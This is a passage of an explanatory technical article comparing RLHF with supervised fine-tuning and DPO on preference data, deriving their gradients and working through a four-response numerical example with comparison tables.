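# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and supervised training on preference data: what the gradient gains

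## Preference data and the ways to train on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Developers can also train on the same judgements without reinforcement learning. They can have the model imitate the answers people preferred, or train it directly to favour those answers over the ones people turned down. Both alternatives are supervised learning and are simpler to run, so researchers have tried to find out what, if anything, reinforcement learning adds.

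### What a comparison records

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Papers call the preferred response in a pair the chosen response and the other the rejected response.

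The label records only relative quality, so two excellent answers or two useless ones would produce the same kind of label. The chosen answer in this pair is correct, since Zuma left office in 2018, but every response to a prompt may be wrong and one is still chosen. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that a chosen answer is often just less bad than the alternative. The label usually omits the size of the gap too. Some developers ask annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of five or eight points, and then reduce the rating to a binary signal before training.

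The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged than the other answer, and one label cannot show which of these features mattered. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things combined in a single preference score, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. A model trained on many such pairs may learn either to answer correctly or to write longer answers.

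Labels are also noisy. In the paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

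$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to move it. The developer supplies responses and training raises their probability token by token, by minimising

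$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Developers also use this loss in pretraining, on different text. It requires a response worth copying, but people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

### Turning comparisons into scores

To get from comparisons to a quantity that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

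$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. The model accommodates noisy labels because the lower-scored response can still win. But it assumes a single scale of quality for all annotators, which Liu and colleagues count among its weaknesses because annotators differ in expertise and values.

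Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Pairs therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, because the comparison label has no zero point. Ouyang and colleagues chose one by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the pairs by minimising

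$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If the model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss is about 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31.

### The RLHF pipeline

InstructGPT set the standard three-stage recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage. For the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. The final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy.

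The objective in that last stage has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. If training has doubled the probability of a response, the penalty subtracts $0.69\beta$ from its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text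 it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The policy produces text by sampling discrete tokens, so developers cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the text. They instead use a policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, takes several small steps on each batch of samples and limits how far each step can go. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, takes one step per sample. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

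PPO requires a lot of memory and compute. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the baseline. The policy must also generate text throughout training.

Current recipes have more stages. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That recipe begins with SFT on about a million examples, followed by training on about a million preference pairs and then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Such checks can replace the reward model in mathematics and coding, but they do not help with requests for advice or poems.

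### Three things called supervised classification

"Supervised classification" on preference data can refer to three different procedures, so a claim about whether RLHF beats it means little unless the reader knows which one.

Winner-only fine-tuning is SFT on the winners of preference pairs, without using the losers. Papers also call it Preferred-FT, Pref-FT or Binary FeedME. The classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, and each token of the winner is the correct class at its position. In the South African example, the model learns to predict "As", then "of", and so on to the end of GPT-4's answer, and nothing in the loss refers to Zuma. With unlimited data, the method would reproduce the distribution of winners in the dataset, whatever their quality.

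Reward modelling is binary classification in which the input is a pair of responses and the label is the one that won. Liu and colleagues show that freezing the underlying network and training only its last layer is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The resulting model can score responses but cannot write them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself as the classifier of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

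$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

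The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. DPO puts it where the reward model's score used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

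DPO uses the same loss as reward modelling, but the policy being trained does the scoring. An answer's score depends on the factor by which training has changed its probability relative to the reference model, so GPT-4's answer beats "Jacob Zuma" to the extent that its factor is larger. DPO needs no second training stage because the trained classifier is already a policy.

RLHF therefore contains a supervised classifier, and in theory, adding a policy-gradient stage after it could gain nothing over DPO. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows, and that DPO and RLHF aim at the same optimal policy. The policy-gradient stage also adds no new human judgements, because its fresh responses are scored by a model that learned about preferences only from the fixed set of pairs. Tajwar,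 Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the equivalence would hold in practice only with full coverage of the possible responses and infinite computation. Any real advantage must therefore come from how each method behaves when coverage and computation are limited.

### Where an advantage could come from

The main methods differ in three properties. The table also includes online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs from the policy and has them labelled. It also includes two ways to use a reward model without a policy gradient. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies SFT to the model's own samples that score highest or pass a check.

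| Method | Uses the loser | Samples from the current policy | Trains a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | Often; people or another model can label the pairs instead |
| Best-of-n | Only to fit the reward model | No, from a fixed model | Yes |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Only to fit the reward model | Once at the start, or in repeated rounds | Yes, unless a check replaces it |
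| RLHF with PPO, REINFORCE or GRPO | Only to fit the reward model | Yes | Yes |

The losing response in a preference pair is one possible source of the gain, because it is an example of what the model should avoid. A method can use it through a negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of a particular response. DPO applies a negative gradient to the losing responses in the dataset. PPO never trains the policy on those responses, but it lowers the probability of the policy's own samples when they score below the baseline, so Tajwar and colleagues class both methods as having a negative gradient. Fine-tuning only on winning responses and rejection-sampling fine-tuning have none.

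On-policy methods also train on fresh samples from the current model, including any new mistakes it has picked up. An offline method trains on a fixed dataset, which may consist of responses the policy would rarely generate, and the policy drifts further from that dataset as it learns. Lambert notes that "on-policy" is also used more loosely for preference data from the current family of models, even when training on it is offline in the strict sense.

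The separate reward model might itself help. Judging a response may be easier to learn than producing one, so a dedicated scorer could learn more from the same pairs than a policy that must learn both. The reward model can also score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen, like the 31,000 in InstructGPT's last stage. Standard DPO cannot use such prompts, so in a simple comparison, PPO and DPO may differ in the amount of data they use as well as in their algorithms. The source of the pairs also matters, because imitating the preferred responses can teach a model little if it already writes equally good ones.

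## One comparison put through four training losses

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. An annotator compares A with C and prefers C. Nobody has judged B or D. Each training method turns this label into a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the objective fastest. The gradients differ, even between methods designed to reach the same final policy.

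The policy computes its probabilities from logits, unrestricted numbers $z$ that the softmax function converts into a distribution:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this example the four logits are the only parameters, so each can move on its own. The responses of a real model share parameters, and raising one tends to raise similar ones too. The general formulas below cover both cases, and all the updates to the policy contain the gradient of a response's log-probability:

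$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The log-probability of C is $z_C - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative is $1 - \pi(C)$ with respect to C's own logit and $-\pi(j)$ with respect to the logit of any other response $j$. This gives $g(C) = (-0.50, -0.30, +0.85, -0.05)$, in the order A, B, C, D.

### Winner-only fine-tuning

Winner-only fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi(C)$, so each step moves the logits along $g(C)$. This raises C's logit and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities. It pushes B down by 0.30 only because B is likely, although the annotator never saw B and might have preferred it to C. It pushes A down the most, by 0.50, but would do the same if C had beaten D instead, because the loss doesn't depend on which response lost.

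*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes the update for all these methods as a sum of log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so a winner counts the same whether it was far better than its rival, barely better, or chosen by an annotator's mistake. The update shrinks as C becomes more likely, since $1 - \pi(C)$ approaches zero, but this depends only on how well the model imitates C, not on whether it can distinguish C from A.

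### The Bradley-Terry reward loss

The reward model's loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is C's score minus A's. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, so by the chain rule the reward model's parameters move along

$$-\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = \big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,C) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,A)\big)$$

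The weight in front is one minus the probability that the model gave the actual outcome. It is 0.5 if the model scores A and C equally, 0.27 if it already scores C one point higher, and 0.73 if it scores A one point higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong, including some that are mislabelled.

If the reward model had a separate free score for each response, this step would raise C's score, lower A's and leave B and D unchanged. The reward model can score B and D only because it is a network that generalizes from other pairs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) stress in *RLHF Deciphered* how far it has to extrapolate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, and annotators see a handful. Many reward functions fit the judged responses perfectly, but almost all of them are wrong on other responses.

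For the rest of the example, suppose the reward model has learned from enough other pairs to score A, B, C and D correctly, at 0, 1, 2 and 3. D is then the best response, but the policy writes it only one time in twenty.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the policy's own responses, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The reward is a fixed number for each response, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the gradient from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

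$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, g(y)\big]$$

The identity turns a sum over every possible response into an average over samples. A developer can estimate this average by drawing a few responses, scoring them, and multiplying the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward.

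One more fact about $g$ matters for much of this section. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[g(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as $b$ does not depend on which response was sampled:

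$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, g(y)\big]$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the baseline as a control variate, which in statistics is a quantity with a known average that is subtracted to cancel noise. In the example, the policy's average reward is 0.75. If the developer estimates the gradient from a single sample, the variance of the estimate, summed over the four logits, is 1.24 without a baseline and 0.49 with a baseline of 0.75. The gap can be much wider, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score leaves those unchanged. If the reward model had scored the same responses at 10, 11, 12 and 13, the variance would be about 80 without a baseline and still 0.49 with the new average as the baseline.

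The example is small enough to compute the expected gradient exactly. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the formula for free logits, which is each response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - 0.75\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad (-0.375,\; +0.075,\; +0.1875,\; +0.1125)$$

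All four logits move. B's logit, which winner-only fine-tuning pushed down, now rises because B's reward of 1 is above the average. D's reward exceeds the average by 2.25, far more than any other response's, but its logit moves less than C's because the formula multiplies that difference by D's probability of 0.05. In practice, about two in three batches of eight samples contain no D at all.

Mei and colleagues show how severe this can get. Suppose that the best of three responses earns 5, the other two earn 4, and the policy writes the best one 2% of the time. The average reward is then 0.98 below the maximum, but the gradient's length is only 0.024. They proved that repeated exact steps eventually reach the best response, with a shortfall of at most a constant divided by the number of steps. That constant grows sharply if the best response becomes rare at any point.

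### What PPO adds

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of samples once, since after an update they no longer come from the current policy. Generating text is expensive, so PPO takes several steps on the same batch. It corrects for the change in the policy by multiplying each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled:

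$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The correction becomes noisier as the two policies move apart. PPO therefore clips the ratio and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response turned out with token $t$ than expected under the policy before that token. A token's contribution to the gradient becomes zero once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ if the advantage is negative. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and each response in the example is a single token. Samples of C then stop raising its probability once it exceeds 0.18, and samples of A stop lowering its probability once it falls below 0.40. Updates from other samples can still move a response's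 probability past these limits. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step.

PPO also has to divide credit between tokens, because the reward model scores only the finished response. Its value model, also called the critic, predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose C has three tokens and earns 2, and the value model predicts 0.75 before the first token, 0.75 before the second and 1.60 before the third. The prediction did not change after the first token, rose by 0.85 after the second, and ended 0.40 below the actual reward. PPO can use these differences as the advantages (0, 0.85 and 0.40), which gives most of the credit to the second token but depends on the value model being accurate. It can instead subtract each prediction from the final reward, which gives 1.25, 1.25 and 0.40. These estimates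 depend less on the value model but are noisier. A setting called $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, blends the two methods.

The KL penalty enters through the reward. PPO subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ at every token, and over a whole response these subtractions add up to the penalty in the RLHF objective. The gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y) - b\big)\, g(y)\Big]$$

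The penalty $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the same quantity that DPO uses as its implicit reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect on the first step. The penalty then grows for responses that training has made more likely and becomes a bonus for those it has made less likely. GRPO, as Shen and colleagues describe it, usually adds the penalty to the objective as a separate term instead of including it in the reward.

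### Deriving DPO from the penalised optimum

DPO starts from the policy at which this tug-of-war ends. Rafailov and colleagues find it by rewriting the RLHF objective for one prompt. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(y)}\right], \qquad u(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

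The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, produces the formula for $\pi^*$ given earlier, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the first term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

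In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 multiply the starting probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing the results by their sum, 3.43, gives optimal probabilities of 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. D rises from 5% to 29%, far more than the first policy-gradient step suggested. At this policy, every response has the same reward after the penalty, $\log 3.43$ or 1.23, so none is above the baseline and the penalised policy gradient is zero.

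DPO can use log ratios as scores because $Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses in a pair, and the numbers bear this out. C's probability at the optimum has a log ratio to its starting value of 0.77, and A's has a log ratio of -1.23, so they differ by exactly 2, the gap between the two rewards. Write $m$ for the margin in DPO's loss, C's implicit reward minus A's. The derivative of the logistic loss is the same as before, the reference model's probabilities are constants, and the gradient of $m$ is $\beta(g(C) - g(A))$. DPO therefore moves the policy along

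$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big(g(C) - g(A)\big)$$

On the first step the policy equals the reference model, so $m$ is zero and the weight $1 - \sigma(m)$ is 0.5. Both $g(C)$ and $g(A)$ subtract the probability of each response, so these terms cancel in $g(C) - g(A)$ and leave $(-1, 0, +1, 0)$. The entire decrease falls on the logit of the loser, A, and the logits of B and D do not change.

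*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that DPO does not change the probability of a response that appears in no comparison. In the example, this is true of the logits of B and D but not of their probabilities, which together take up whatever probability A loses and C does not gain. The paper's general point about coverage still holds, because DPO cannot favour D over B without a label involving one of them, or parameters that they share with judged responses.

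When annotators disagree about a pair, the weight allows the updates from their opposing labels to balance. Suppose that many annotators compare A with C and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If C's reward is higher by 2, C wins 88% of the time. When the policy's implicit rewards also predict 88%, the 88% of labels favouring C each have a weight of 0.12 and the 12% favouring A each have a weight of 0.88, so the two sides cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a general version, in which a small DPO step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to the gap between how often it actually wins and how often the policy's implicit rewards predict it will. With a single label, there is no opposing update. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so repeated training on the same pair widens the margin without limit.

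Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, so that training only raised the winner's log-probability and lowered the loser's. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A loser's log-probability has no lower bound, so without the weight, training could keep lowering it indefinitely.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the probabilities must change before the weight substantially reduces the update. Pan and colleagues note that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 2 requires the ratio of C's probability to A's to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If C started at 50% among the four responses, for example, its probability could at most double, so A would have to become vanishingly rare. Long texts need a less extreme change at each token, since a change of about 10% at each of 200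 tokens compounds to a similar factor. DPO applies the same weight to every token, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it lowers the probability of the sound parts of a losing answer along with the mistake.

### The probabilities after one step

Learning rates differ between methods, so each step in the table is scaled to lower A's logit by 0.5. The logits of B, C and D then change by (-0.30, +0.85, -0.05) under winner-only fine-tuning, (0, +0.50, 0) under DPO and (+0.10, +0.25, +0.15) under the exact policy gradient.

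| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Winner-only fine-tuning | 0.328 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.051 |
| DPO | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| Policy gradient | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.218 | 0.066 |

Winner-only fine-tuning moves the most probability to C, some of it taken from B. D's probability rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the logits of A and B fall further. DPO multiplies the probabilities of both B and D by 1.11. The policy gradient raises B's probability the most in absolute terms, because B is common and slightly better than average.

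The table has no row for the reward model because its loss does not change the policy. The table also can't be used to rank the other three methods, because winner-only fine-tuning took the longest step. For a very small step of a fixed length, the policy gradient raises the average reward fastest by definition. DPO's direction raises it 90% as fast, and winner-only fine-tuning's direction 70% as fast.

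DPO does well here partly because of which pair the annotator saw. Suppose the annotator had instead compared C and D, and correctly preferred D. A DPO step that lowers C's logit by 0.2 and raises D's by 0.2 reduces the average reward from 0.750 to 0.741. C is three times as likely as D, so it loses more probability than D gains, and most of the difference goes to A. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, the chance that a response from the trained model beats one from a chosen competitor. In this example, the loss on the pair improves while the win rate against the starting policy drops to 49.7%. Labels on other pairs would correct the problem.

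The policy gradient looks much more like DPO when the developer estimates it from two samples. If each response's baseline is the other's reward, the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)$$

This also raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, but it weights the update by the reward gap, whereas DPO uses the policy's own prediction error. GRPO includes each response's own reward in the group average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, so for a pair the gradient is half as large but points the same way.

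GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when a program marks each answer right or wrong, the step equals that standard deviation times the difference between the average $g$ of the right answers and the average $g$ of the wrong answers. With one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the step is $\tfrac{1}{2}(g(y_w) - g(y_l))$. DPO's first step on the same pair is this step multiplied by $\beta$.

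### When the loser adds no new direction

It might seem that winner-only fine-tuning discards half of the information in a pair. How much it really loses depends on who wrote the responses. Suppose that the current policy wrote both, independently, and an annotator then decided which is the winner. The label only sorts the two responses, so

$$g(y_w) + g(y_l) = g(y_1) + g(y_2)$$

Each response on the right is an ordinary sample from the policy, and the average of $g$ over such samples is zero. Taking expectations of both sides gives

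$$\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)] + \mathbb{E}[g(y_l)] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[g(y_w)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]$$

On average, only raising the probability of winning responses moves the policy in exactly the same direction as also lowering the probability of losing ones. The proof holds for any annotator, even one who is noisy, biased or choosing at random.

The example shows how this fits with B's fall after C beat A. If annotators judge many pairs drawn from the policy, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the proportions of wins for A, B, C and D are 0.351, 0.337, 0.224 and 0.088. The average of $g(y_w)$ is this distribution minus the policy's, or (-0.149, +0.037, +0.074, +0.038), and the average of $g(y_l)$ is its negative. B's logit now rises because the increases when it wins outweigh the decreases when other responses win. The signs match the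 exact policy gradient because a response's share of the winners is twice its probability times its chance of beating a random sample from the policy. Fine-tuning on fresh winners is therefore itself a policy-gradient step, in which the reward is the chance of winning.

The loser still reduces noise. Half the difference $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ equals the winner's gradient minus $\tfrac{1}{2}(g(y_w) + g(y_l))$. This subtracted term averages zero, so the loser works as a control variate, like a baseline. In the example, the variance of the update from one pair is 0.71 with the winner alone and 0.29 with both responses, so winner-only fine-tuning would need about two and a half times as many pairs for an equally precise estimate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to a method that averages $g$ over successful answers only. It subtracts the average of $g$ over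 all the answers, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

The identity applies to DPO's first step, when every pair has the same weight. Later the weights differ between pairs, so a weighted sum of $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ need not average to zero, even if we keep sampling new pairs from the policy.

### Pairs from an older policy or another model

The average of $g$ is zero only over responses from the current policy. If the responses come from some other distribution $q$, their average gradient in the four-logit example is $q - \pi$, which points from the policy towards the source. The winner's gradient then has two parts:

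$$\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big] + (q - \pi)$$

The first part comes from the labels. The second pulls the policy towards whatever produced the responses, and would do so even if the labels were random. DPO's first step keeps only the part from the labels. The table shows this for pairs from the policy and from two invented models. The weak model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the strong one writes C and D equally often.

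| Source of the pairs | Part from the labels | Pull towards the source | Winner-only fine-tuning (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy | (-0.149, +0.037, +0.074, +0.038) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (-0.149, +0.037, +0.074, +0.038) |
| A weak model | (-0.074, +0.074, 0, 0) | (+0.300, -0.100, -0.150, -0.050) | (+0.226, -0.026, -0.150, -0.050) |
| A strong model | (0, 0, -0.116, +0.116) | (-0.500, -0.300, +0.350, +0.450) | (-0.500, -0.300, +0.234, +0.566) |

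With the weak model's pairs, winner-only fine-tuning raises the probability of A, the worst response of all. Annotators usually prefer B to A when they see both, but most pairs contain A twice, so A is still the most common winner. Subtracting the losers removes the pull toward the weak model's common responses and moves probability from A to B. With the strong model's pairs, most of what the policy can gain comes from the pull toward that model's responses. Winner-only fine-tuning raises both C and D, while the labels alone only move probability from C to D.

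Pairs also become outdated when they were sampled from the policy being trained. As training changes $\pi$, the old policy becomes the source $q$, and the gradient of winner-only fine-tuning gains a term that pulls $\pi$ back towards $q$. This term grows until it cancels the term from the labels, which happens when $\pi$ matches the distribution of winners. In the example, this policy wins 55.7% of comparisons with the original. Zhang and Ranganath derive the exact limit on this win rate as 50% plus twice the variance, across the original policy's responses, of their chance of beating a random response from that policy. If the responses are all equally good, the variance is zero and the model gains nothing from imitating its own winners.

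DPO can reach a higher win rate with the same stale pairs. If there are enough of them and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, it reaches the penalised optimum, which beats the original policy 68.3% of the time when $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ moves the optimum closer to a policy that always writes D, which would win 87.5% of the time. Winner-only fine-tuning could also exceed 55.7%, but only if the developer sampled and labelled new pairs from the updated policy.

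Pan and colleagues analysed DPO with fixed winners from people or a stronger model and losers sampled from the current policy. These losers are ordinary samples, independent of the winners, so the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero. They therefore affect the expected update only through DPO's weight. For small $\beta$, that effect is mainly a KL penalty, which makes the method nearly the same as fine-tuning on the winners alone with that penalty.

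Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT. They used the best of five responses to each prompt as the winner. The model initially scored 12.7 on a test of general conversation that corrects for the length of answers. With prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, winner-only fine-tuning raised the score to 35.8 and DPO with fresh losers raised it to 37.6. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. As predicted, the losers added little compared with the winners. The result applies to winners from an outside source paired with unselected samples. It doesn't show how much a loser helps when both responses come from a fixed dataset.

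### What the updates can gain over imitation

All the updates to the policy multiply $g(y)$ by a number, and they differ in that number and in where the responses come from.

| Method | Responses in the update | Multiplier on $g(y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-only fine-tuning | Winners in the dataset | 1 |
| DPO | Winners and losers in the dataset | $+\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ for the winner, $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ for the loser |
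| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a pass-or-fail check | The model's own samples | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail |
| Policy gradient | The current policy's samples | Reward minus baseline |
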